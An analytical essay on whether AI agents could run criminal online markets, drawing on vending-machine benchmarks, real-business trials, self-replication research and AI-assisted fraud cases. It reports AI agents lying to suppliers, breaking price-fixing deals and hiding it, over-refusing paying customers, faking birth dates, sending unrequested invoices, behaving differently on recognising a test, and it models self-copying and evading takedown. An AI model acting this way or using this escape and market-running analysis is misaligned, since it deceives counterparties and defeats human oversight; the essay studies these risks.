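Customers could still fool the improved Claudius. During a vote on the new chief executive's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed one suggestion. Claudius believed it, and then announced that Mihir, a staff member, had been elected the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control. On a criminal market, anyone who convinced the agent that they were its owner could ask for the money in escrow. Anthropic had limited that kind of damage by making Claudius go through a person for every purchase.

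### A simulated year of trading

An office shop is a single trial with unusual customers, so Andon Labs also uses a simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, that it can repeat with many models. The agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers on the web, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, reliable ones can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent's score is the money in its account after a simulated year.

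In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it with $16,484, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The top score has been rising by about $822 a month. Chinese models trail Western ones by roughly 111 days on this test. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, this gives a rough idea of how far open-weight models lag.

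AI agents still have a lot of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, almost four times Gemini's score. But that figure is a calculation, and a person who had to find the strategy during the year might make much less.

The scores may also understate what some models can do. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, came 12th, with $9,628. It recognised the test and recalled details from the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible set-up and customers' complaints as test questions. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and its weak bargaining meant it paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the result. An agent on a criminal market would have better reasons for suspicion,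 because some of its customers would be police, but distrusting everyone would still reduce its profits.

### Lying and price-fixing

In another version of the test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. In July 2026, Andon Labs published results from games between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes one game in which all three agents were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

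Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it to the "management" address the agents had been given. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to management and demanded a penalty for Opus. Management never intervened in any game.

Opus soon became the worst offender, breaking 11 agreements across all the runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and paid customers just $8.54 in refunds over six games. It noted that price-fixing could violate US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. TechFeed adds that after breaking a deal with Kimi, Opus kept quiet about it for a week. It also became a wholesaler without being told to, and offered its competitors bulk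 discounts if they followed its retail prices.

Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be true because Anthropic used a standard set of audits, while Andon Labs told the agents to make as much money as possible. The agents may also have behaved worse because they knew the business was simulated. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, doesn't find that reassuring, since nobody has shown that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

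Later models behaved differently, but not consistently better. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. In one run, it told a new supplier that each of its old distributor's prices was about a fifth lower than it really was. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and kept goods it had never been charged for.

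GPT-6 Astra earned more than any of these models and never lied, so lying evidently wasn't necessary for a high score. An owner who wanted an honest agent might be able to choose one without giving up much profit. But users of an anonymous market couldn't easily check which model they were dealing with.

The test also rewards bad behaviour more than a real market would. Only the balance on the last day counts, so an agent near the end of its year has no future sales to protect and little reason to pay a refund. A human operator planning an exit scam is in the same position.

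### Shops with human staff

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and the task of making a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, games and prints. By August 2026 it had made sales but no profit, according to *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026).

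Luna manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, but people do the physical work. It hired two full-time employees, whom Andon Labs formally employs and pays, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Andon Labs' café in Stockholm works similarly. Its agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offers. The café also passed a Swedish labour inspection. Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news, credits an agent called Mona, presumably the café's manager, with 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales, but sales alone don't show whether the café makes money.

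An episode at Andon Market in August suggested that people still took part in some decisions at these businesses, although Petersson had said at a Fortune conference in June that agents were running them without any human decision-makers. One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but forgotten it, so it only gave warnings and arranged extra training. Staff at Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider. Luna then recommended dismissal, which the staff reviewed and carried out. "We saw that a human boss would probably fire them much sooner," Petersson said.

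An agent running a market could make the same mistake with a dishonest vendor, issuing warnings while complaints kept arriving. This weakness is probably easy to reduce, since ordinary software can count complaints and suspend a vendor automatically. Writing software for every rule an agent might forget would be harder.

Petersson also admitted that the agents do best when the business is simple. About 25 Fortune journalists tested another Andon agent, Vendo, by asking it to buy things for a conference. It turned down requests for firearms and marijuana, and it wasn't fooled by a forged letter on hotel notepaper. But when it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before the conference.

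### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs then tested the strongest public models with real online businesses. It published the results on 5 December 2026 as *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, which covers 15 businesses, five for each of three models. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the rules. Each business started with $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, card processing, web hosting and email. The agents had to come up with their own business ideas, deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. They could not use cold outreach, meaning messages to people who hadn't asked for them.

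All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending (revenue plus loss) | Total loss | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $447 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $1,013 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $1,282 | $256 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

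GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent an average of only $65 per business on advertising, according to Faisal. It refused to accept websites' terms of service and asked for human help 21 times. It also applied the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Gemini 4 Neon was more independent, but it twice entered false birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have.

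Fable was the only model that sold steadily. Its highest-revenue business printed funeral programmes at short notice. That business took in $338 from two sales but lost $503, the largest loss of the 15 businesses. Across its five businesses, Fable spent about $156 per sale and received about $63.

Every sale in the trial came through Google Ads. Of the people who clicked on Fable's ads, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had reached 4% with the same number of clicks and the same average sale, its revenue would have been about $1,640, nearly enough to cover its spending. This ignores the cost of filling the extra orders, but it suggests that Fable wasn't hopelessly far from breaking even.

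A trial this short can't show whether an agent can run a profitable business. Many businesses that later succeed lose money in their first three days, because they pay for a website and advertising before they have regular customers. Three days is also too short to get repeat orders or build a reputation. The ranking favours caution, and Andon Labs didn't give people the same $1,000 and 77 hours, so there is no direct human comparison. The trial does show that agents can set up a business, take payments and deliver something strangers will pay for within a few days.

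The ban on cold outreach may have reduced the agents' sales, but an earlier experiment suggests it wasn't their main problem. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), researchers gave seven models $300 each, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could, with no rule against contacting strangers. The agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. One of them, running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, hit its email limit and began sending strangers invoices instead, because the payment company would deliver those for it. Agents billed people a total of $12,431 for work nobody had ordered, and the researchers cancelled the invoices.

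Starting with an existing product did not help much either. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent took over a working iPhone app for 24 hours. It made several useful changes to the code, but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66, with no new revenue.

These were all new or tiny businesses, and the agents may do better with more time. But they have trouble with other work too. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

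### From a shop to a marketplace

An agent running a marketplace would avoid some of the mistakes that lost Claudius money. A marketplace holds no stock, so the agent couldn't sell goods at a loss, as Claudius did with metal cubes. Vendors set their own prices, and the software automatically collects a fixed percentage as commission. The agent could still give away money through refunds.

Dozens of simultaneous requests would also be easier for an agent to handle in a market than they were for Vendo, which had to keep track of many purchases at once. A market's software already records every order and payment, and the owner could give each dispute to a separate copy of the agent, which would need to read only that case and the parties' histories.

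The agent would also be cheap. A simulated year of Vending-Bench takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and costs about $104 with GPT-6 Sol, or roughly two to three cents a message. If a market the size of Empire had 43 disputes a day and each took 20 messages, the agent would cost about $26 a day at three cents a message. One human moderator on Silk Road's pay cost at least $137 a day. Long cases with many photos would cost more, and a stronger model might cost several times as much, but an established market could easily afford it.

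Starting a marketplace is much harder than running a shop. A shop needs only customers, but a marketplace needs both buyers and vendors, and each group has little reason to join without the other. The agents in these trials had trouble attracting even one group. An illicit market also couldn't openly buy Google ads, which produced every sale in MMM-Bench.

Small commissions make this worse. At Incognito's 5% commission, a market would earn $5.40 from an average Empire order of $108. If it had to spend $156 to win a buyer, as Fable did for each sale, that buyer would have to place 29 orders before the market got its money back. A regular drug buyer might take a couple of years to do that, longer than many markets last. The comparison is crude because drug markets attract customers mainly through forums and word of mouth, but an agent would still have to get noticed there.

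Markets sometimes gain customers because a rival goes offline, as Hansa did when AlphaBay went down. A new market that already had some vendors could grow the same way, so its success might depend more on when its rivals closed than on how well the agent ran it.

Researchers have studied AI agents in two-sided markets mostly as traders rather than as market operators. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulation in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold for competing businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. These agents came close to the best possible choices only with ideal search results, and did worse as the market grew.

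Ordinary software ran that marketplace, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could do an operator's job. It does suggest that if buyers sent AI agents to shop for them, an operator could steer most of the sales by using search to control which offers arrived first. The operator could also charge vendors for early placement.

### How errors add up

A test that lasts three days can miss rare mistakes that would ruin a business over a year. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error in each decision, and that the errors are independent. The chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without one is

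0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A market with 43 disputes a day would reach 1,000 rulings in a little over three weeks. Even an agent that was right 99.9% of the time would more likely than not have made at least one serious error by then.

If a second system checks the agent's decisions and catches nine out of ten serious errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of making 1,000 decisions with no uncaught serious errors rises to about 90%. But if the checker is a copy of the same model and catches only half of the errors, that chance is about 61%.

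The 0.1% error rate is an assumption, and it is probably too high for errors that destroy a business. GPT-6 Astra's five runs of Vending-Bench 2 took at least 15,000 messages in total, and its scores varied too little for any run to have ended in collapse. If 0.1% of messages contained a ruinous error, the chance of 15,000 messages without one would be about one in three million. A common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) puts the rate of ruinous errors below about 0.02%.

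That figure probably overstates how well an agent operator would do, though. The simulation is fairly forgiving, because an agent that pays too much for soft drinks can earn the money back the next week. Its suppliers also can't pass on what they learned from cheating the previous agent, whereas criminals on a forum would quickly share a trick that worked.

Errors matter most when they can't be undone. A market can restore a deleted listing or repay a buyer who lost a dispute unfairly, and a wrong ruling on an average order costs only about $108. But the market can't recover cryptocurrency sent to a thief or take back a message that revealed where its servers were. An owner could let the agent make reversible decisions alone and require a check on the rest.

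Even a simple delay before each payment would leave time to catch the agent's mistakes, but it would also give the agent's owner more money to steal. In the earlier example of a market with $8 million in monthly sales and $3 million in escrow, holding every payment for three more days would add about $0.8 million to escrow. Theft would then become worthwhile for the owner at a closure risk of about 9.5% a month, instead of 12.3%.

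## What would an agent still need from people and companies?

Andon Labs set up bank accounts, web hosting and email for the agents that ran its online businesses. Nobody would do that for an agent running a criminal market, except perhaps its owner. Such an agent would need six things from outside: computing power, a model, hosting, ordinary money, proof of identity and people to do physical work.

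| Input | What it is for | If the agent has an owner | If it has no owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Running the agent, and the model too if it is open-weight | The owner buys or rents it | The agent has to rent it, or use other people's machines without permission |
| A model | Making decisions | The owner pays a model provider or downloads an open-weight model | The agent has to keep an account open, or find enough computing power for an open-weight model |
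| Hosting | Keeping the site and its order records online | The owner rents a server | The agent has to renew the rental and replace any host that drops it |
| Ordinary money | Paying suppliers that refuse cryptocurrency, and the owner's own spending | The owner converts cryptocurrency through an exchange or a middleman | The agent needs it only for suppliers that refuse cryptocurrency |
| Proof of identity | Opening accounts with exchanges, banks and some hosting companies | The owner uses their own documents or someone else's | The agent has to pass checks meant for people, or get a person to pass them |
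| Human hands | Errands, phone calls, repairs and some identity checks | The owner or the staff | The agent has to hire strangers |

An agent with no owner could hold cryptocurrency without proving its identity, because whoever has the private key controls the money. It would need to prove its identity mainly when a supplier asked it to.

Such an agent would probably start with working accounts and a paid-up server from its owner. If the owner died or walked away, it could keep operating until a card expired or a company asked for identity documents again. It might be months before it became clear whether the agent could manage alone.

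### Four levels of independence

*Self-Sovereign Agent*, published in April 2026, uses its title for an AI system that gets and spends its own resources and keeps running without human help. It describes four levels on the way there:

- At level 1, the agent can use tools, but a person supplies its accounts, computing power and money. That person can easily switch it off.
- At level 2, the agent holds its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on one host or on an account tied to somebody's identity, so losing either can stop it, however rich it is.
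- At level 3, the agent can rent new machines, copy its keys and memory to them and carry on there. Shutting down one machine no longer stops it.
- At level 4, the agent can also change its own tools and methods when companies change their rules or a source of income dries up.

The paper also considers who would get the profits. Each copy of the agent could keep its own money, all the copies could share one account with their developer, or each could keep what it needs and pass some of the surplus to the developer. The paper predicts that arrangements that pay the developer will appear first, because developers have more reason to build them. If that is right, most of the first self-supporting agents will have owners, and investigators can try to trace the payments to them.

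Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, is a partial example of a self-supporting agent. But most agents that hold their own funds depend on a single source of income, typically joke cryptocurrencies, so a change in one platform's policies could cut it off.

### Paying the bills

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period, E[R], at least covers its running costs:

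E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are, in order, running the model, using outside tools, renting computers and storage, paying transaction fees, and redoing failed work.

A hypothetical market with 12 orders a day would earn $1,944 in a 30-day month at the commission used earlier, $5.40 an order. If the model costs $1 an hour, about what the developer of one cheap model reports under some settings, running it nonstop would cost $720 a month. Assuming another $200 for tools, $500 for computers, $100 for transaction fees and $180 for repeated work, the total cost would be $1,700, leaving a surplus of $244.

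The market breaks even at about 10 or 11 orders a day, compared with Empire's 4,300. An established market could therefore easily pay for its agent, but a new one has no orders, and at these costs $1,000 of starting money would run out in less than 18 days.

Even with 12 orders a day, the agent would be in a weak position. The formula leaves out advertising, wages for anyone it hires and compensation for its mistakes. If it repaid three users who had wrongly lost disputes over $108 orders, it would spend $324 and lose money that month. The condition also uses average revenue, but the agent would still owe its bills in months when revenue was below average. Two weeks offline would cost about $790 in bills alone, more than three months of surplus.

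The agent might earn its starting money through lawful work. *Self-Sovereign Agent* mentions one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The paper also warns that an agent built for lawful work could discover that crime pays better. Training a model to respect the law makes this less likely, but according to the paper, training alone probably wouldn't prevent it.

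### Obstacles to supporting itself

The paper gives four reasons why agents can't yet support themselves reliably, and some of its evidence is already old.

One reason is that agents rarely finish paid work to a professional standard. The paper cites the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a client would accept it. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, says the median project is worth $200 and took a person about 11.5 hours.

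The paper's figure of 2.5% is the share of projects on which the best agent succeeded when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models do substantially better. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 8.3%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Fable 5 attempted only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to it, but would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

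Those scores don't mean that the agents would have made a profit. The projects were worth over $144,000 in total, an average of about $600 each, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each one and the other models up to $50, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time and earned $600 for each success, it would have taken in about $97 per project and lost $53. Opus 4.8 would have roughly broken even. The agents may have spent less than the limit, which would improve these results, or succeeded mainly on cheap projects, which would make them worse. They also didn't have to find clients, which was the hardest part for the agents that ran real businesses. However, an agent could support itself by taking only the kinds of job it does well.

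Another problem, according to the paper, is that few tests measure both what an agent earns and what it costs to run. This is less true now that Vending-Bench 2 and MMM-Bench track both spending and sales, though MMM-Bench leaves out the cost of running the models.

Long jobs are another problem, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Agents have become much better at them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in early 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that, where progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating what an adversary would do. A market's operator needs all three, because the market's users include thieves and police.

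The last obstacle is adaptation, because an agent that changes its own instructions may break something that used to work. There has been some progress here too. When Anthropic researchers had small models leave notes for later copies of themselves, success at one setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.

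That task's success was easy to check, but an agent would find it much harder to tell whether a new way of judging disputes was better than the old one. 新智元 reported that when the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges for the Remote Labor Index, the judges overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. An agent that graded its own changes as generously could record an improvement when its performance had actually declined.

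### Starting copies faster than others remove them

An agent reaches level 3 when it can start new copies faster than companies and police shut down the old ones:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Suppose an agent has ten copies, and each starts another every four weeks on average (0.25 a week) and survives for five weeks on average (a takedown rate of 0.20 a week). The number of copies then grows by about 5% a week and reaches about 37 after half a year (10 × e^(0.05 × 26)). If hosting companies raise the takedown rate to 0.30 a week, copies survive for a little over three weeks on average, and their number falls from ten to fewer than three over the same period.

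An agent that meets the condition can still die out by bad luck. If copies start and stop independently at the first pair of rates, an agent with one copy has an 80% chance of eventually having none (0.20 / 0.25). With ten copies, the chance is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). However, copies that share a payment account or model provider are not independent, because one decision by the company providing it could stop them all. *Self-Sovereign Agent* argues that control by companies and governments would make such agents rarer but not rule them out, because an agent can spread its copies across several hosts and countries.

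Copying would help the agent more than it would help the market. A second copy brings in no new buyers, and in the earlier example the $244 surplus wouldn't pay for its computers. The market also has one set of orders and one pool of escrow. If ten copies held the escrow keys, police would have ten places to look for them, and two copies that lost their connection to each other might both try to pay out the same money. If only one copy held the keys, police could close the market by seizing that copy, even though the other nine would survive.

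RepliBench, a set of tests created by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the skills an agent would need to copy itself, including passing the identity checks used by financial services and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives follow-up results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The tasks were simplified and took place in a controlled setting, and AISI has seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously. But the results are more than a year old, so current models are probably better.

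An agent might avoid rental companies altogether by taking over other people's devices. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with models small enough to run on such devices. The researchers ran one small model, slowly, across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. They also planted a self-copying program in a simulated network of eight machines. Of the open-weight models they tested, only the fairly large GLM-5.2 completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match it by the end of 2026.

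Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan reported that the researchers had told the program to spread and that the target machines required no password. These are fair objections to the idea that such programs will soon spread by themselves. They matter less for a criminal market, whose owner could give the same instruction, although real devices would still be harder to enter. Speed and reliability are bigger problems for a market. A slow model could still settle disputes, most of which can wait a few hours, but the site and its order records need more reliable hardware than a hijacked television. Taking over each device would also be a new crime and would give the device's owner a reason to complain.

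METR considered whether agents could do something similar inside the companies that build them by starting a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in early 2026 agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

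An agent running a market would start with fewer resources than one inside an AI lab, since it would have no access to the lab's computers or its best unreleased models. But it might be harder to find. An AI company can search all of its own machines, whereas an agent that rented computers from a dozen companies could be stopped only if each company noticed it or someone told them all where to look.

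### Hiring people

An agent can try to hire a person for jobs that require a physical body or a passport. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents do this directly, and it reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 task offers that were public on 20 February. One offer, posted by an account named "Clawdia", was for someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink.

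Of the 303 offers, 99 (32.7%) came from software connected to the site, and the rest came through its ordinary web pages. Many of the 99 arrived in bursts. One account posted 20 offers with a median gap of 28 seconds, much faster than most people type. This suggests that software sent the offers, but it doesn't prove that an agent decided to send them. A person could have written the 20 offers and used a simple program to post them. An agent that used the web pages would also have looked like a person. Workers had no way to tell whether a person or an agent had posted an offer, because the site labelled the poster as human on 300 of the 303 offers, including all 99 that came from software.

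Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse:

| Kind of abuse | Offers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering or checking information | 12 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Fraudulent accounts | 8 | Creating up to 100 email accounts |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Following an account for $1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Registering with a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |
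| Impersonation | 4 | Attending job interviews as someone else |
| Help with login codes | 1 | A $60 request for help with a one-time code |

Some of these are doubtful, such as the request for photographs of a glacier in the information-gathering group, which is probably harmless. The offers most relevant to an agent running a market involve identity. The referral offers paid people $3 to $5 to pass an exchange's identity checks, and another offered $150 for each verified financial account. The $150 offer drew 35 applications, so people who would consider lending their names are evidently not hard to find. The exchange could still freeze such an account, and the person who opened it could lead police to whoever paid for it.

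The researchers then tested seven simple screening rules, which looked for things like account-creation keywords, requests to move to a private messaging app, and low-paid tasks with places for many workers. Together the rules flagged 52 offers, and only one was a false positive. This result probably overstates how well the rules would work on new offers, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the same 303 offers and confirmed two borderline cases as abuse after a rule had caught them. The reported numbers also don't quite match, since the rules supposedly caught 51 genuine cases, while the six kinds of abuse add up to 35. A poster who knew the rules could also reword an offer to avoid being flagged. For example, a market's agent that needed someone to restart a server could describe the job truthfully and leave out what the server was for.

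Few of the offers led to a recorded hire. Mehta and Deshkumar write that 295 of the 303 offers were at least partly filled, but this can't be right, because 168 were still open and 50 had been cancelled. The 295 seems to be the number of workers hired for 12,049 places, which would be 2.4%, though the paper gives 0.8% elsewhere. Many people applied, with almost 30,000 applicants even by the lower of the paper's two totals.

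Some posters may have been getting work done without paying for it. Of the 37 offers marked as completed, 35 had no recorded worker. One researcher applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. The site was two weeks old, so its hiring rate may have risen since. But an agent that needed dependable help would have to convince workers that it would pay.

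An agent would also have to decide whom to trust. *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes a hypothetical agent that traffics drugs and recruits human contractors to distribute them. An undercover officer could apply, and the agent could judge the application only by messages, photos and documents. Ulbricht had little more to go on when he trusted the federal agent posing as "Cirrus".

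## What has been seen so far of AI in criminal markets?

The closest thing to a precedent is Molt Road, a marketplace website for AI agents that appeared at the end of January 2026. Its creator, who first called it Open Road, described it as "Silk Road but for agents". Agents could register and trade, while people could only watch.

On 1 February, Hudson Rock's *The Autonomous Adversary* (2026) called the site a black market where agents traded stolen logins, malicious add-ons and previously unknown software flaws. Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen passwords, supported this with a screenshot of the listings.

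### What happened on Molt Road

*Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces* (Cardiet, 2026) covers about the first two weeks of Molt Road, a marketplace site for AI agents. Apparently a single developer, whom Cardiet does not name, built it in under a week. Early versions had categories for substances, weapons and documents. The listings included leaked training data, forged access codes and "memory wipe services", and agents could complete daily quests by posting offers and making sales. Officially, the site's credits were fake and its listings were roleplay.

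Nobody has shown that an illegal sale took place. Cardiet saw dozens of agents and a record of trades, but trades in fake credits are weak evidence of real sales. A language model playing a black-market dealer can advertise a stolen database without having one. Cardiet works for Vectra AI, which, like Hudson Rock, sells protection against such threats, and there seems to be no independent evidence of a real sale.

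The number of independent traders is also unclear. Many of the agents presumably came from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents where Molt Road had a profile. Hudson Rock was alarmed that Moltbook had grown to nearly 900,000 agents within three days. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that only about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's agents, an average of nearly ninety agents each. People may also have written some of the posts themselves, which *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) warns can happen on such sites. On Molt Road, one person could easily have controlled both the buyer and the seller in a trade.

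Within days of the site attracting attention, its categories had bland names such as "consulting" and its listings were gone. The developer discussed moving to real payments, and the site apparently held some cryptocurrency by 8 February. That day, a post on Moltbook alleged that money could leave the site's account while its records showed that the withdrawal had failed. The poster claimed to have contacted the team, received no answer and moved the remaining funds out to protect them. The developer did not publicly confirm any of this, but relaunched Molt Road the next day as a game with no real money.

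Cardiet argues that Molt Road differed from earlier criminal markets because agents replaced the human operators. This seems wrong, because the agents replaced the buyers and vendors, while a person still chose the categories, renamed them and ended the payments. A drug market run by an agent would be almost the reverse, with an AI operator and human customers. Ordinary software ran Molt Road's escrow, and when someone on a discussion site asked who would judge whether a seller's work was good enough, there was no clear answer.

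It does show that one person can now build marketplace software cheaply. If the report of the flaw is accurate, it also shows that software built in a week can easily lose its users' money.

### Card shops and fraud services

Better evidence comes from companies that sell AI models, because they can examine what criminals asked the models to do. Anthropic (2025) described several fraud businesses that used its Claude models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added cases from December 2025 to August 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a group in Cambodia, and Bîzgă's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* (2026) summarises how the group used ChatGPT.

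Security companies have found other cases. Trend Micro obtained a month of one hacker's sessions with Google's Gemini. *Criminal marketplace sells infostealer logs with AI-written profiles of their owners* (Markovic, 2026) describes a marketplace for stolen logins that Hudson Rock discovered.

| Business | What the AI did | What people did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation-only shop for stolen cards | Wrote and improved the shop's software | Owned and ran the shop | Anthropic, 2025 |
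| Stolen-card shop on Telegram | Helped develop the shop and steal data | Chose targets, reviewed the stolen data, ran the shop | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Marketplace for stolen logins | Wrote a profile of each victim for buyers to search | Ran the site and advertised it on forums | Markovic |
| Ransomware seller | Wrote code the seller apparently couldn't write | Set prices and dealt with buyers on forums | Anthropic, 2025 |
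| Chatbot for romance scammers | Wrote messages to victims on request | Ran the service; its customers chose the victims | Anthropic, 2025 |
| Scam operation in Cambodia | Invented personas, translated chats, wrote advertisements | Ran the scams, some of them possibly under coercion | Bîzgă |
| Hacker with a small network of hijacked computers | Moved the control server and operated the network | Directed the AI from day to day | Trend Micro |

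In all seven cases, a person ran the business and used AI as a tool, which is the lowest of the three degrees of automation. None of these accounts describes a model admitting vendors, ruling on disputes or controlling escrow. Most of the businesses had little need for that because they sold only their own goods or services.

The Telegram card shop belonged to a French speaker whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. The shop sold card details along with a map of the victims' addresses, and its branding imitated the French national police. The owner did some of the development work using AI access stolen from a hacked company. Even with AI, the owner exposed the address of one of their servers and the access codes for several Telegram bots, the sort of mistake that has led police to market operators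 before.

The hacking that supplies such shops is much more automated than the shops themselves. Another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate copied login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Chinese-speaking espionage group's agents kept collecting documents and looking for software flaws while their owners were away. People still chose the targets, but if an owner left agents to run a market for that long, the agents would be close to operating it themselves.

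Hacking probably came first because its results are easy to check, unlike rulings on disputes. An agent can tell whether a stolen password works, so it can keep trying until it succeeds.

The hacker in Trend Micro's logs gave an AI the task of moving a service from one server to another, which a market's operator also has to do. There were only eight hijacked computers, all in one dental clinic, and the files needed to rebuild the control system came to about 5 kilobytes. A market would be harder to move because it also has order records, users' balances and escrow keys, and losing any of these could ruin it.

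### Selling and customer service

The marketplace for stolen logins is the clearest case of AI doing part of a market's daily work. Its stock comes from infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords and other data from a victim's computer. AI writes a profile of each computer, describing who seems to own it, where they work and which of their accounts are worth buying. Buyers can search the profiles in ordinary language. One $10 listing was for a computer at a Canadian eye clinic, with 11 saved passwords, and described it as probably being at the front desk.

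Hudson Rock matched several of the logs to real infections, some less than a day old. It could not confirm that the operator held tens of millions of logs, as claimed, or that anyone had completed a purchase. Anthropic had already reported in August 2025 that a member of the criminal forum XSS was using Claude to build similar profiles from stolen data. About 15 months later, a marketplace was advertising such profiles to anyone who deposited $100.

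The ransomware seller is the best evidence that AI lets people enter a trade they couldn't have entered before. The seller, based in the UK, charged $400 to $1,200 for malicious software that locks a victim's files. Anthropic concluded that the seller couldn't have built the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. Anthropic inferred this from the seller's requests, and people sometimes ask for help with things they could do alone. Still, the case suggests that AI could also help someone with little technical skill start a market.

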